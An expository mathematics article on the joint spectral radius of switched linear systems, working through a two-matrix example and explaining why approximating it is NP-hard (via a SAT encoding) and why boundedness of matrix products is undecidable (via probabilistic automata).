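# The joint spectral radius and the computational hardness of deciding whether a switched system is stable

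## The joint spectral radius as worst-case growth under switching

A switched linear system has a state vector x(t) that changes by the rule x(t+1) = M x(t), where the matrix M can change at each step but always comes from a fixed finite set. The joint spectral radius of that set, written ρ, is the largest growth factor per step that long products of its matrices can reach. The state converges to zero from every starting point and under every sequence of matrices exactly when ρ is below 1.

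Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced the joint spectral radius, ρ, in a three-page note in 1960. It has since appeared in work on wavelets, error-correcting codes, combinatorics and control. *An annotated bibliography on the convergence of matrix products* (Kozyakin, 2023) lists more than 450 works on it and related topics. Much of that literature is about how hard ρ is to compute. Approximating it to high accuracy is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no method is fast on all inputs unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Whether ρ is at most 1 is undecidable, which means that no method gives the right answer on every input.

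### Two controllers on one plant

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Suppose its state obeys x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t), where F describes what the plant does by itself, u(t) is the command to the actuators, and G describes how the command acts on the state. A linear controller sets u(t) = K x(t) for some fixed matrix K. Substituting this into the plant equation gives x(t+1) = (F + GK) x(t). The matrix F + GK, called the closed-loop matrix, describes the plant and controller together.

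Two controllers with gains K₁ and K₂ give two closed-loop matrices for the same plant. If control switches back and forth between the controllers, as between a task controller and a backup, the result is a switched linear system, and each matrix is called a mode. Under arbitrary switching, the modes may follow one another in any order, with no limit on how often they change. This assumption is cautious because it covers every switching rule a designer might write, as well as any switching that a fault or a confused operator might cause.

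A small pair of modes is enough to show what can go wrong. Take a plant with two state coordinates and one actuator on each, and suppose that both coordinates shrink by a factor a per step when nothing acts on them. The first controller adds a times the second coordinate to the first. The second controller adds a times the first coordinate to the second. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, the two modes are

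A = a · (1 1; 0 1) and B = a · (1 0; 1 1).

The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and it equals the long-run growth rate per step of the matrix's powers. A system with one mode is stable exactly when this number is below 1. Both A and B have a as their only eigenvalue, so at a = 0.7 each is stable on its own. The k-th power of A is aᵏ · (1 k; 0 1), so its upper-right entry, k · 0.7ᵏ, grows at first, reaching 1.03 at k = 3, but falls to 0.016 by k = 20.

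The state grows if the two modes alternate, starting with B from the state (1, 1). Leaving out the powers of a, the state runs through (1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 5), (8, 5) and on through the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 per step. Multiplying by a = 0.7 at each step reduces that growth factor to about 1.13, which is still above 1. After 20 steps the larger coordinate is 17,711 · 0.7²⁰, or about 14. Under A alone, each step adds the second coordinate to the first, but the second decays, so the first eventually decays too. Alternation prevents this because B adds the first coordinate to the second.

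*The Joint Spectral Radius* (Jungers, 2009) opens with a similar pair of matrices, each with spectral radius 0.943, whose product has spectral radius 1.751. Testing each mode separately therefore does not, in general, establish that the switched system is stable. Jungers shows that it does suffice if the matrices are all symmetric or all upper triangular, because ρ is then the largest of their spectral radii. This can fail when one matrix is upper triangular and the other is lower triangular, as with A and B in the pair above.

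### The definition, and why the norm does not matter

To measure growth under all switching sequences at once, one needs a measure of the size of a product. A matrix norm ‖M‖ does this. The Euclidean norm of M is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector's ordinary length, and the row-sum norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. Both have the property that ‖MN‖ is at most ‖M‖ · ‖N‖. Rota and Strang's definition takes all products of k matrices from the set, finds the largest norm among them, converts it to a rate per step by taking the k-th root, and lets k grow:

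ρ = lim (k → ∞) max ‖Mₖ ⋯ M₂M₁‖^(1/k).

The limit always exists. A product of length j + k splits into a piece of length j and a piece of length k, so its norm is at most the largest norm at length j times the largest norm at length k. Fekete's lemma then implies that the sequence converges to its infimum, so the value computed at any single k is an upper bound on ρ.

The individual terms depend on the choice of norm, but the limit does not, because any two norms on matrices of a given size differ by at most a constant factor c, and the k-th root of c tends to 1. Rota and Strang also proved that ρ can be characterized without long products, as the infimum, over all operator norms, of the largest norm of any single matrix in the set. So for any number above ρ, however close, there is a vector norm under which no single mode stretches a vector by more than that factor.

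Jungers gives a short proof, due to Marc Berger and Yang Wang. It starts by dividing every matrix by ρ + ε for some small positive ε. Products of the scaled matrices shrink in the long run, so they stay bounded. The proof then defines the new length of a vector x as the greatest Euclidean length that x reaches under any product of scaled matrices, including the empty product, which leaves x unchanged. Applying a scaled matrix to x cannot increase this new length, because any product applied to the result is also a product applied to x, and so was already counted. Each scaled matrix therefore has norm at most 1 under the new length, and each original matrix has norm at most ρ + ε.

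The running pair shows why all the modes have to share one norm. If the second coordinate is measured in units ten times smaller, A becomes a · (1 0.1; 0 1), whose Euclidean norm is about 1.05a, close to its spectral radius. But the same change of units turns B into a · (1 0; 10 1), whose norm is about 10.1a. The joint spectral radius ρ is the infimum, over all choices of a shared norm, of the larger of the two modes' induced norms.

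The infimum over norms is not always attained. The single matrix (1 1; 0 1) has spectral radius 1, but no norm gives it the value 1. If one did, all the matrix's powers would have norm at most 1, which is impossible because their upper-right entry grows without bound. A norm that attains the infimum is called extremal.

### Computing the same number from eigenvalues

Worst-case growth can also be measured with periodic switching. If a product P of k modes is repeated forever, the state grows, for a suitable starting point, at an average rate per step equal to the spectral radius of P raised to the power 1/k. No periodic switching sequence can produce a growth rate above ρ, so each product gives a lower bound on ρ. Ingrid Daubechies and Jeffrey Lagarias defined the generalized spectral radius as the upper limit, as k grows, of the largest such rate for products of length k, and conjectured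 that it equals ρ for every finite set of matrices (recounted in Lins and Peperko, 2025, *The Berger-Wang formula for order-preserving homogeneous maps on cones*). Berger and Wang (1992) proved the conjecture for all bounded sets in *Bounded Semigroups of Matrices*.

This theorem is not obvious, because the spectral radius of a product can be far smaller than its norm. In an unbounded set, long products can have large norms but small eigenvalues. For example, if the set consists of the matrices (1 n; 0 1) for every whole number n, every product has spectral radius 1, but the norms are unbounded. Even with only two matrices, the largest spectral radius among products of a given length may not converge as the length grows. For (0 1; 0 0) and (0 0; 1 0), it is 1 at every even length and 0 at every odd length, which is why the definition uses an upper limit rather than an ordinary limit.

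Berger and Wang argued through the algebra that the matrices generate. The proof in Jungers is more geometric. We scale the set so that ρ = 1 and first suppose that the matrices are irreducible, meaning that no line, plane or other proper subspace is mapped into itself by all of them. By a theorem of Nikita Barabanov, there is then a norm in which no mode lengthens any vector and, for every vector, at least one mode preserves its length. Starting from a vector of length 1 and always choosing such a mode gives a trajectory that stays on the unit sphere. The sphere is compact, so the trajectory must come back arbitrarily close to an earlier point. The product of the modes used in between barely moves that point, and by a lemma of Ludwig Elsner, such a product has an eigenvalue close to 1. Reducible sets break up into irreducible blocks, and the argument applies to each.

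Lins and Peperko extend the theorem beyond matrices to certain families of nonlinear maps on polyhedral cones. These maps preserve order and respect scaling.

For the running pair, both characterisations can be evaluated by hand. The product AB is a² · (2 1; 1 1), whose largest eigenvalue is (3 + √5)/2 · a², or about 2.618a². Its square root gives the lower bound ρ ≥ φa, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. The Euclidean norm of A is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA = a² · (1 1; 1 2), which is also (3 + √5)/2 · a². B has the same norm by symmetry, so neither mode stretches any vector by more than a factor of φa, and ρ ≤ φa. The two bounds are equal, so ρ = φa, or about 1.618a.

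At a = 0.7 the joint spectral radius is 1.13, so the switched system is unstable although each mode is stable. At a = 0.6 it is 0.97, and the state decays to zero under every switching sequence. The threshold between the two cases is a = 0.618. *An Explicit Counterexample to the Lagarias-Wang Finiteness Conjecture* (Hare, Morris and colleagues, 2010) studies the same two matrices with a variable weight on the second. Its main technical theorem implies that at equal weights, every sequence that attains the maximum growth rate uses each mode half the time in the long run. With unequal weights, the worst sequence can be one that never repeats.

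### Stability, and the case ρ = 1

A switched system is stable when every trajectory tends to zero, from every starting state and under every switching sequence. If ρ < 1, the system is stable, because there is a number r < 1 such that all products of length k have norm below r^k for all sufficiently large k, so the state tends to zero.

The converse is harder to prove. Suppose that ρ is at least 1. Then at every length some product has norm at least 1, but these products may not fit together into one infinite sequence, so every infinite sequence might still send the state to zero. This happens for an unbounded set given by Jungers, which consists of half the identity matrix and all matrices of the form (0 k; 0 0). A single factor of the second kind can be arbitrarily large, but any product containing two of them is zero. Every infinite product therefore tends to zero, even though the norms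 at each length are unbounded.

Berger and Wang proved that this cannot happen for bounded sets. If ρ is at least 1, then from any nonzero state some mode keeps the length, measured in Barabanov's norm, from falling. Choosing such a mode at every step gives a single trajectory that does not converge to zero. So a system with finitely many modes is stable exactly when ρ < 1. Work on distributed averaging relies on the same link between ρ and infinite products. *On Determining the Convergence Rate of an Infinite Product of Stochastic Matrices* (2026) uses it to relate ρ to how fast products of stochastic matrices (nonnegative matrices whose rows sum to 1) converge.

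At ρ = 1 the system is not stable, but its state may still stay bounded. This happens when the set of matrices is product-bounded, meaning that the entries of all its finite products stay below one fixed number in absolute value. A set is always product-bounded if ρ < 1 and never if ρ > 1, but at ρ = 1 both outcomes occur. The running pair with a equal to 1 divided by the golden ratio has ρ = 1, and since the Euclidean norm of each mode is then exactly 1, no product ever stretches a vector. The single matrix (1 1; 0 1) also has ρ = 1, but its powers grow without limit. They grow only in proportion to the number of steps, which is too slow to affect a growth rate per step.

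A set of matrices is product-bounded exactly when some operator norm gives every matrix in it a value of at most 1. This lemma goes back to Rota and Strang, and Berger and Wang prove it again. An irreducible set with ρ = 1 is always product-bounded, so slow unbounded growth at ρ = 1 requires a nontrivial invariant subspace shared by all the modes. One part of the state can then keep adding to another without being affected in return. The running pair is irreducible because A preserves only the horizontal axis and B preserves only the vertical axis.

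### Squeezing ρ between two bounds

The two characterisations together give an algorithm. For each length k, it forms every product of k modes and takes the largest spectral radius as a lower bound and the largest norm as an upper bound, both raised to the power 1/k. As k increases, the upper bounds converge to ρ, and so do the best lower bounds found so far. For the running pair, the Euclidean norm gives an upper bound equal to ρ at k = 1. With the row-sum norm instead, the algorithm gives the following bounds, in multiples of a.

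| Length k | Number of products | Lower bound at this length | Upper bound at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.618 | 1.732 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.551 | 1.710 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.618 | 1.682 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.582 | 1.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.618 | 1.644 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.618 | 1.631 |

The lower bound equals the joint spectral radius at k = 2. The upper bound improves slowly, and each further improvement takes exponentially more computation because m modes give mᵏ products of length k. With two modes, computing a billion products per second, length 50 takes about 13 days and length 60 takes more than 36 years.

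The search can skip some products. A product and its cyclic rearrangements (ABB, BBA, BAB) have the same spectral radius, so only one of them needs checking. If the matrices have nonnegative entries, a product can be discarded when another of the same length is larger in every entry. Branch-and-bound methods discard products that provably cannot affect the answer at the required accuracy. Jungers reports that such simple methods sometimes do well when the matrices are few and small, though they all take exponential time in the worst case. More efficient methods compute bounds by searching for a good norm instead of examining long products.

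The search takes much longer when ρ is close to 1. In the row-sum norm, proving the running pair stable at a = 0.6 requires checking all 64 products of length 6. At a = 0.61 it requires length 13 and 8,192 products. At a = 0.618, where ρ is about 0.99995, it requires length 2,868, and the number of products has more than 860 digits. If ρ is exactly 1, the search never ends. A product with spectral radius above 1 would prove ρ > 1, and a length at which the largest norm is below 1 would prove ρ < 1, but neither exists. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, point out that all the known approximation procedures share this defect. An algorithm can compute ρ to any requested number of digits and still fail to determine on which side of 1 it lies.

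### What "NP-hard" and "undecidable" mean

Both terms apply to a problem, which is a question together with all its possible inputs. "Is ρ at most 1 for this pair of matrices?" is one instance of a problem. The size of an instance is the number of bits needed to write it down. An algorithm solves the problem only if it halts with the correct answer on every instance. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is always at most a constant times a fixed power of the size. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

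The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false, such as "p or q", "not p or r", and "not q or not r". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true at once. In this example, setting p and r to true and q to false does. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one may mean trying a great many, since n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. The class NP consists of the problems whose yes-answers have a proof that can be checked quickly, as a satisfying assignment can for SAT.

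SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time translation turns any instance of any NP problem into an instance of SAT with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if SAT can be translated into it in the same way. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Almost nobody believes that P equals NP, but nobody has disproved it, so NP-hardness results include the condition "unless P = NP".

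Blondel and Tsitsiklis warn against reading too much into such a result. It excludes an algorithm that is both fast and correct on all instances, but it does not exclude methods that are slow only on rare, contrived inputs, or fast approximations where a rough answer is enough. Engineers routinely solve many NP-hard problems. Jungers wrote in 2009 that he knew of no practical problem that had remained unsolved because its joint spectral radius was too hard to compute.

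Undecidability is a stronger obstacle, since it remains however much time is allowed. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If the program stops, running it will confirm this, but if it never stops, running it will never reveal that. No method of analysing the program's text can settle every case either, as a short argument shows. Suppose that some program H always answered the question correctly. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "does not halt". Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

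Other problems can be shown to be undecidable by translation, just as with NP-hardness. If every instance of an undecidable problem can be rewritten as a question about matrices, an algorithm for the matrix question would solve the original problem, which is impossible. No single procedure can therefore handle every instance of the matrix question, although particular instances can still be easy, as with the running pair, which took a few lines of arithmetic.

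The search at ρ = 1 runs forever, like a program that never halts, but this does not prove undecidability, because another method might stop. Decidability depends on the exact question. The condition ρ ≤ 1 is undecidable, and so is product-boundedness. Stability is the condition ρ < 1. Blondel and Tsitsiklis described its decidability as unsettled in 2000, and Jungers still listed it as an open problem in 2009.

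## A satisfiability problem written as two matrices: why approximation is NP-hard

The search through long products takes exponential time. Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997), in *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices*, proved that no approximation method can be both highly accurate and fast on every input unless P = NP. They translated SAT into a question about the joint spectral radius of two matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. The idea came from an earlier proof by Christos Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes.

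### From clauses to two graphs

The construction starts with a formula with n variables x₁, …, xₙ and m clauses, and deletes any clause that contains both a variable and its negation, since it is always true. It then lays out a grid with a row of n + 1 nodes for each clause and one further row of n nodes, the satisfied row, for clauses that the assignment has already made true. Adding a single start node s gives m(n + 1) + n + 1 = (n + 1)(m + 1) nodes.

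Two directed graphs, G₀ and G₁, share these nodes but have different arrows. Tokens move along the arrows, one arrow per step. In both graphs, s has an arrow to the first node of every clause row, so one token at s becomes m tokens, one for each clause. At the j-th node of a clause row, G₁ represents setting xⱼ to true, so its arrow leads to the satisfied row if the clause contains xⱼ without a negation. G₀ represents setting xⱼ to false, so its arrow leads to the satisfied row if the clause contains "not xⱼ". In every other case, the arrow leads to the next node in the same clause row.

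In both graphs, tokens in the satisfied row move along it and return to s from its last node. A token reaches the last node of a clause row only if none of the n choices made that clause true. That node has no outgoing arrow, so the token disappears at the next step.

The matrices A₀ and A₁ each have one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the corresponding graph has an arrow from node j to node i, and 0 otherwise. If the state vector lists the number of tokens at each node, multiplying it by A₁ moves every token along the arrows of G₁.

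Tokens that leave s together reach each variable xⱼ at the same step. A single matrix acts on all of them at that step, so xⱼ has the same value in every clause. Any switching sequence therefore gives a series of assignments, one per pass. Each pass takes n + 2 steps: one to leave s, n to set the variables and one to return. The two matrices have the same effect on the tokens in the first and last steps.

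The formula used earlier to explain SAT has the clauses "p or q", "not p or r", and "not q or not r". Its three variables and three clauses give two 16×16 matrices. Here is one pass for the assignment where p and r are true and q is false.

| Step | Matrix | What the tokens do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | either | The token at s becomes three, one at the head of each clause row |
| 2 | A₁ (p true) | The first clause's token drops into the satisfied row |
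| 3 | A₀ (q false) | The third clause's token joins it |
| 4 | A₁ (r true) | The second clause's token joins them |
| 5 | either | Three tokens arrive at s |

One token at s has become three. In general, a pass multiplies the number of tokens at s by the number of clauses the assignment satisfies.

### The gap

Suppose some assignment satisfies all m clauses. The product of the n + 2 matrices that carry out this assignment multiplies the start vector, which has one token at s and none elsewhere, by m. So m is an eigenvalue of the product, and ρ is at least m^(1/(n+2)).

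Now suppose that no assignment satisfies more than m − 1 clauses, and follow a single token from any node. Only s has more than one outgoing arrow, so within n + 2 steps the token has either disappeared or arrived at s, still on its own. From then on, each pass multiplies the number of tokens at s by at most m − 1. The last pass may be cut short with the tokens spread out over the grid, which adds at most a factor of m. After k steps, one token has therefore become at most m · (m − 1)^(k/(n+2)) tokens. Adding up over all starting nodes brings in another constant factor, and constant factors do not affect ρ. This gives

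ρ ≥ m^(1/(n+2)) if the formula is satisfiable,

ρ ≤ (m − 1)^(1/(n+2)) if it is not.

Tsitsiklis and Blondel argue for the second line slightly differently. They claim that every product of n + 2 matrices has row-sum norm at most m − 1 when the formula is unsatisfiable, which is too strong because a product can begin in the middle of a pass. For example, the four clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q" cannot all be true, so m − 1 is 3, but the fourth power of A₁ has row-sum norm 6. The theorem still holds, since growth over many passes depends only on the effect of each full pass. In this example, every assignment satisfies exactly three clauses, and ρ is the fourth root of 3.

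Counting tokens gives the exact value ρ = M^(1/(n+2)), where M is the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Finding M is a well-known problem called MAX-SAT.

The smallest interesting cases have one variable and two clauses, so the matrices are 6×6 and each pass takes three steps. The six nodes are s, two clause nodes, two dead ends and one node in the satisfied row. Only the choice of the second matrix in each pass affects the result.

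| Formula | Second matrix | Token of clause 1 | Token of clause 2 | Tokens back at s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x and not x" | A₁ (x true) | returns | disappears | 1 |
| "x and not x" | A₀ (x false) | disappears | returns | 1 |
| "x and x" | A₁ (x true) | returns | returns | 2 |
| "x and x" | A₀ (x false) | disappears | disappears | 0 |

For "x and not x", one token leaves s and one comes back, whichever matrix is applied, so the number of tokens neither grows nor dies out, and ρ = 1. For "x and x", using A₁ throughout doubles the number of tokens every three steps, so ρ is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The two pairs of matrices differ only in where the second clause's token goes.

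### Which accuracy is hard

With so few clauses, a rough estimate of ρ is enough to separate the two cases. The gap narrows quickly as the formula grows.

| Variables n | Clauses m | Matrix size | ρ at most, if unsatisfiable | ρ at least, if satisfiable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1.26 | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 1.149 | 1.246 | 8.4% |
| 25 | 100 | 2,626 | 1.18553 | 1.18597 | 0.037% |
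| 100 | 400 | 40,501 | 1.06047 | 1.06050 | 0.0025% |

For 25 variables and 100 clauses, the gap is about 0.04%. An estimate that may err in either direction must be accurate to within about 0.02% to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. A computer can still solve this formula by trying all 33.5 million assignments, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰.

Tsitsiklis and Blondel state their theorem in terms of the number of correct digits, k. Unless P = NP, no algorithm computes ρ for two 0–1 matrices of size N to within a relative error of 10⁻ᵏ in time polynomial in N and k. This standard is demanding because each extra digit may add only a modest amount of work. An algorithm could fail to meet this standard and still be useful. For example, its running time might be polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the relative error, so that each further digit might take ten or a hundred times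 longer.

The construction also rules out this weaker kind of algorithm, as Blondel and Nesterov explain in *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius*. The gap is at least 1/(m(n + 2)), so it shrinks only polynomially as the formula grows. For 25 variables and 100 clauses, 1/ε needs to be only a few thousand. An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the size of the matrices and in 1/ε would therefore decide SAT in polynomial time.

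However, the proof gives no reason to think that an estimate with a fixed accuracy, such as 5%, is hard to get. For formulas with at least two clauses, the gap exceeds 5% only if there are at most 7 clauses and at most 12 variables, and those few formulas can be settled by trying every assignment.

Kronecker powers can widen the gap, but they make the matrices too large to be useful. The k-th Kronecker power of a matrix is a larger matrix whose entries are all the products of k entries of the original. Replacing each matrix with its k-th Kronecker power raises both ρ and the ratio between the two cases to the power k, but it does the same to the number of rows. Widening the 0.037% gap to 5% would take the 132nd power, and the number of rows would then have 452 digits, so writing the matrices down would take far longer than solving the original problem.

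A reviewer of the 1997 paper suggested that the hardness of approximating MAX-SAT might be used to rule out some small fixed accuracy. The (n + 2)-th root would shrink the gap here too. Suppose it were hard to tell formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas where at most 90% of them can. With 25 variables, the gap in ρ would be about 0.4%, ten times wider than before, but it would still approach zero as n grew. Blondel and Nesterov later gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy and any fixed number of matrices, so proving that some fixed accuracy is NP-hard to achieve for two matrices would imply P = NP.

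### Deciding stability, and a correction

To decide whether a switched system is stable, one only needs to know whether ρ is below 1, not its value to many digits. Tsitsiklis and Blondel noted that deciding this is also NP-hard, because a fast stability test, applied to scaled copies of the matrices, would give a fast way to approximate ρ. They mention a different, unpublished proof by Leonid Gurvits.

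For the matrices built from a formula, a single scaling is enough. Dividing both matrices by a rational number r inside the gap gives a pair with ρ above 1 if the formula is satisfiable and below 1 if it is not. For 25 variables and 100 clauses, r = 1.1857 gives a ρ of at least 1.0002 or at most 0.9999. Finding r is easy, since one can raise a candidate to the power n + 2 and check that the result lies between m − 1 and m. Because "stable" corresponds to "unsatisfiable", a fast algorithm for deciding stability would also decide satisfiability quickly.

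None of these scaled pairs has ρ exactly equal to 1, so the search through longer and longer products would stop on every pair, though perhaps only after an exponential number of steps. If a pair is unstable, a satisfying assignment gives a short proof, because it can be written as a switching sequence of n + 2 steps and repeated forever. Proving that a pair is stable means excluding all 2ⁿ assignments, and if P is not NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every pair.

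Every hard pair of matrices can arise as the closed-loop matrices of one plant under two controllers. If the plant has one actuator for each state coordinate and keeps nothing of its previous state, then F is zero and G is the identity. Each closed-loop matrix F + GK is then the gain K, so a designer could choose the two scaled matrices as the gains. The hardness result depends on having many state coordinates, but two controllers are enough.

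The original paper mistakenly claimed that deciding stability is NP-hard even when all the entries are 0 or 1. Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997) withdrew the claim in the same volume of the journal, in a one-page note titled *Lyapunov Exponents of Pairs of Matrices, a Correction*. They point out that Gurvits had given a polynomial-time stability test for 0–1 matrices. The corrected statement is that the problem remains NP-hard when all the nonzero entries of both matrices equal the same number. The scaled pairs have this form, with every nonzero entry equal to 1/r. The correction does not affect the theorem on approximating ρ, which does hold for 0–1 matrices.

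Dividing by r turns an easy problem into a hard one. Products of 0–1 matrices have whole-number entries, so any nonzero product has an entry of at least 1. Therefore, either all sufficiently long products are zero and ρ = 0, or ρ is at least 1. We can quickly determine which by superimposing the graphs of the matrices and checking for a cycle. The unscaled matrices A₀ and A₁ always have such a cycle, since any clause with at least one variable has a route from s back to s. They are unstable whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so testing their stability does not help solve SAT.

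### What remains easy for whole-number matrices

In *Efficient algorithms for deciding the type of growth of products of integer matrices*, Jungers, Protasov and Blondel gave a polynomial-time algorithm for matrices with nonnegative integer entries that decides whether ρ is 0, exactly 1 or greater than 1. When ρ = 1, a second algorithm determines whether the products stay bounded.

The test for ρ > 1 looks for a product with a diagonal entry of at least 2. Such an entry means that, under some switching sequence, at least two routes lead from a node back to itself, so each repetition of the sequence at least doubles the number of routes. One case, which is easy to check, is a cycle containing a matrix entry of 2 or more. Otherwise, two routes must separate and meet again. To detect this, the algorithm uses a second graph whose nodes are ordered pairs of the original nodes, with an arrow from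 one pair to another wherever a single matrix allows both moves at once. It searches this graph for a cycle that starts at a pair (i, i), passes through a pair of two different nodes, and returns to (i, i). For matrices of size N, this takes at most about N⁵ operations.

The "x and x" example has such a cycle, in which both tokens start at s, move to separate clause nodes, then to the satisfied row, and then back to s. The "x and not x" example has none, because each matrix sends one of the two tokens into a dead end. For the matrices of a larger formula, the test determines only whether some pair of clauses can be true together, which helps little in deciding whether all of them can.

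The pair graph has N² nodes, so the shortest cycle of this kind has at most N² steps. Therefore, if ρ exceeds 1, it is at least 2^(1/N²). For 6×6 matrices this bound is about 1.019, so ρ cannot lie between 1 and 1.019. If the matrices have fractional entries, ρ can be above 1 and arbitrarily close to it.

Boundedness at ρ = 1 can be decided by a similar search, with three tokens instead of two. The products are unbounded exactly when some single product leads from a node i back to i, from another node j back to j, and from i to j. Each repetition of that product then adds another path from i to j, as in the powers of the matrix (1 1; 0 1). Researchers had known since the 1970s that boundedness is decidable for whole-number matrices, but the older algorithms generated all products up to an enormous length. For matrices with fractional entries, boundedness is undecidable.

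Jungers and colleagues also show that unbounded growth at ρ = 1 is always like a power of the number of steps, with a whole-number exponent below N that a polynomial-time algorithm can find. Periodic switching does not always reach it. One of their examples is the pair

(1 1 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 0) and (0 0 0; 0 1 1; 0 0 1).

Repeating any fixed product of these two matrices makes its entries grow at most linearly with the number of steps. But applying one matrix for the first half of the steps and the other for the second half can make an entry grow quadratically.

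The ability to decide so quickly whether ρ exceeds 1 has been called somewhat surprising, since the corresponding questions about the slowest possible growth, and about average growth under random switching, are NP-hard even for 0–1 matrices. Knowing that ρ exceeds 1 does not make its value any easier to compute. The quick test is also unavailable for matrices with fractional entries, which include most of those that arise in control. Practical methods therefore compute bounds on ρ, and *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026) describes most existing approaches in these terms.

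### Continuous time

Many physical systems evolve continuously, so they are described by dx/dt = A x rather than by a rule for the next step. Gurvits and Olshevsky, in *On the NP-Hardness of Checking Matrix Polytope Stability and Continuous-Time Switching Stability*, proved that deciding stability under arbitrary switching is NP-hard for these systems too. As far as they knew, this was the first hardness result for continuous-time switched linear systems. The problem remains NP-hard even if no mode ever increases the Euclidean length of the state.

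Gurvits and Olshevsky start from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest set of nodes that are all joined to one another. In continuous time, a system can switch between modes so rapidly that it behaves almost like a weighted average of them, so every such average must be stable for the system to be stable under every switching rule. They encode a graph with n nodes in n matrices of size 2n + 2, so that some average is not stable exactly when the graph has a clique of a given size. For these matrices, stability of all the averages is also enough for stability under every switching rule.

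The discrete-time result needs only two matrices, while the continuous-time result needs a number of matrices that grows with their size, though the growth can be as slow as any fixed positive power of the size. The same proof cannot work for a fixed number of matrices, because an algorithm can then check all the averages in polynomial time. It is also unclear how to adapt the discrete-time constructions to continuous time. Gurvits and Olshevsky point to a restricted problem about two nonnegative matrices that is NP-hard in discrete time but easy in continuous time.

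## A probabilistic automaton written as two matrices: why boundedness is undecidable

For matrices of nonnegative whole numbers, fast algorithms decide whether ρ exceeds 1 and whether the products stay bounded. For matrices with fractional entries, no algorithm can decide either question on every input. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) proved this for just two matrices in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*. Their construction resembles the one for SAT, where tokens leave a start node and return to it after a pass of n + 2 steps. In theirs, a pass can take any number of steps, so there is no finite list of passes to check.

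### Automata that move at random

A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one letter at a time and moves at random after each letter. Every letter has its own matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so the matrix is stochastic. A vector π lists the probabilities of starting in each state, and a vector η has a 1 for every accepting state and a 0 for every other state. If the letters of a word w have the matrices P₁, P₂, …, Pₜ, the automaton finishes in an accepting state with probability

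f(w) = πᵀP₁P₂ ⋯ Pₜη,

where πᵀ is π written as a row. The emptiness problem is to decide, given an automaton and a threshold λ between 0 and 1, whether the set of words with f(w) above λ is empty.

One example is an automaton with two states and a single letter, whose matrix is P = (1/2 1/2; 0 1). It starts in state 1, and state 2 is accepting. Each letter moves it from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/2, and once in state 2 it stays there. After t letters it is in state 2 with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, which is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 for the first four values of t. If λ is 0.9, the set of words accepted with probability greater than λ is not empty, because it contains the four-letter word.

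### The restart matrix

Blondel and Tsitsiklis add one more matrix to those of the automaton:

P* = (1/λ)ηπᵀ.

The restart matrix's row for an accepting state is πᵀ divided by λ, and its other rows are zero. They suggest picturing volumes of fluid instead of probabilities. One unit of fluid starts spread over the states according to π, and the letter matrices move it around without changing the total. The restart matrix discards the fluid in the non-accepting states, multiplies the rest by 1/λ, and redistributes it according to π.

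Reading a word w and then restarting therefore turns one unit into f(w)/λ units. If f(w) is above λ, repeating this makes the volume grow without limit. In matrix terms, πᵀP₁ ⋯ PₜP* = (f(w)/λ)πᵀ, so f(w)/λ is an eigenvalue of a product of t + 1 matrices, and ρ is at least (f(w)/λ)^(1/(t+1)), which is above 1 when f(w) is above λ. The matrices here act on a row vector, from left to right. Transposing all of them gives a switched system in the usual form, with the same ρ.

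Now suppose that no word exceeds λ, and take any product of the matrices. If it does not contain P*, it is stochastic, and its row-sum norm is 1. If it contains P* more than once, some product Q of letter matrices, possibly empty, stands between two neighbouring copies. Writing w for the corresponding word,

P*QP* = (1/λ)η(πᵀQη)(1/λ)πᵀ = (f(w)/λ)P*.

Since f(w)/λ is at most 1 and no entry is negative, replacing P*QP* with a single P* never decreases any entry of the whole product. Repeating this leaves Q₁P*Q₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ are stochastic, and its row-sum norm is at most 1/λ. Products of every length therefore have norm at most 1/λ, so ρ is at most 1. Blondel and Tsitsiklis reach the same bound using an auxiliary projection matrix. They reverse an inequality in one line of the printed proof, which then says that ρ ≤ 1 exactly when f(w) exceeds λ for every word w, but their argument proves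 the correct version.

For these matrices, the products stay bounded if and only if no word has acceptance probability above λ, and the same condition determines whether ρ is at most 1. An algorithm that decides either boundedness or whether ρ ≤ 1 would therefore decide whether such a word exists.

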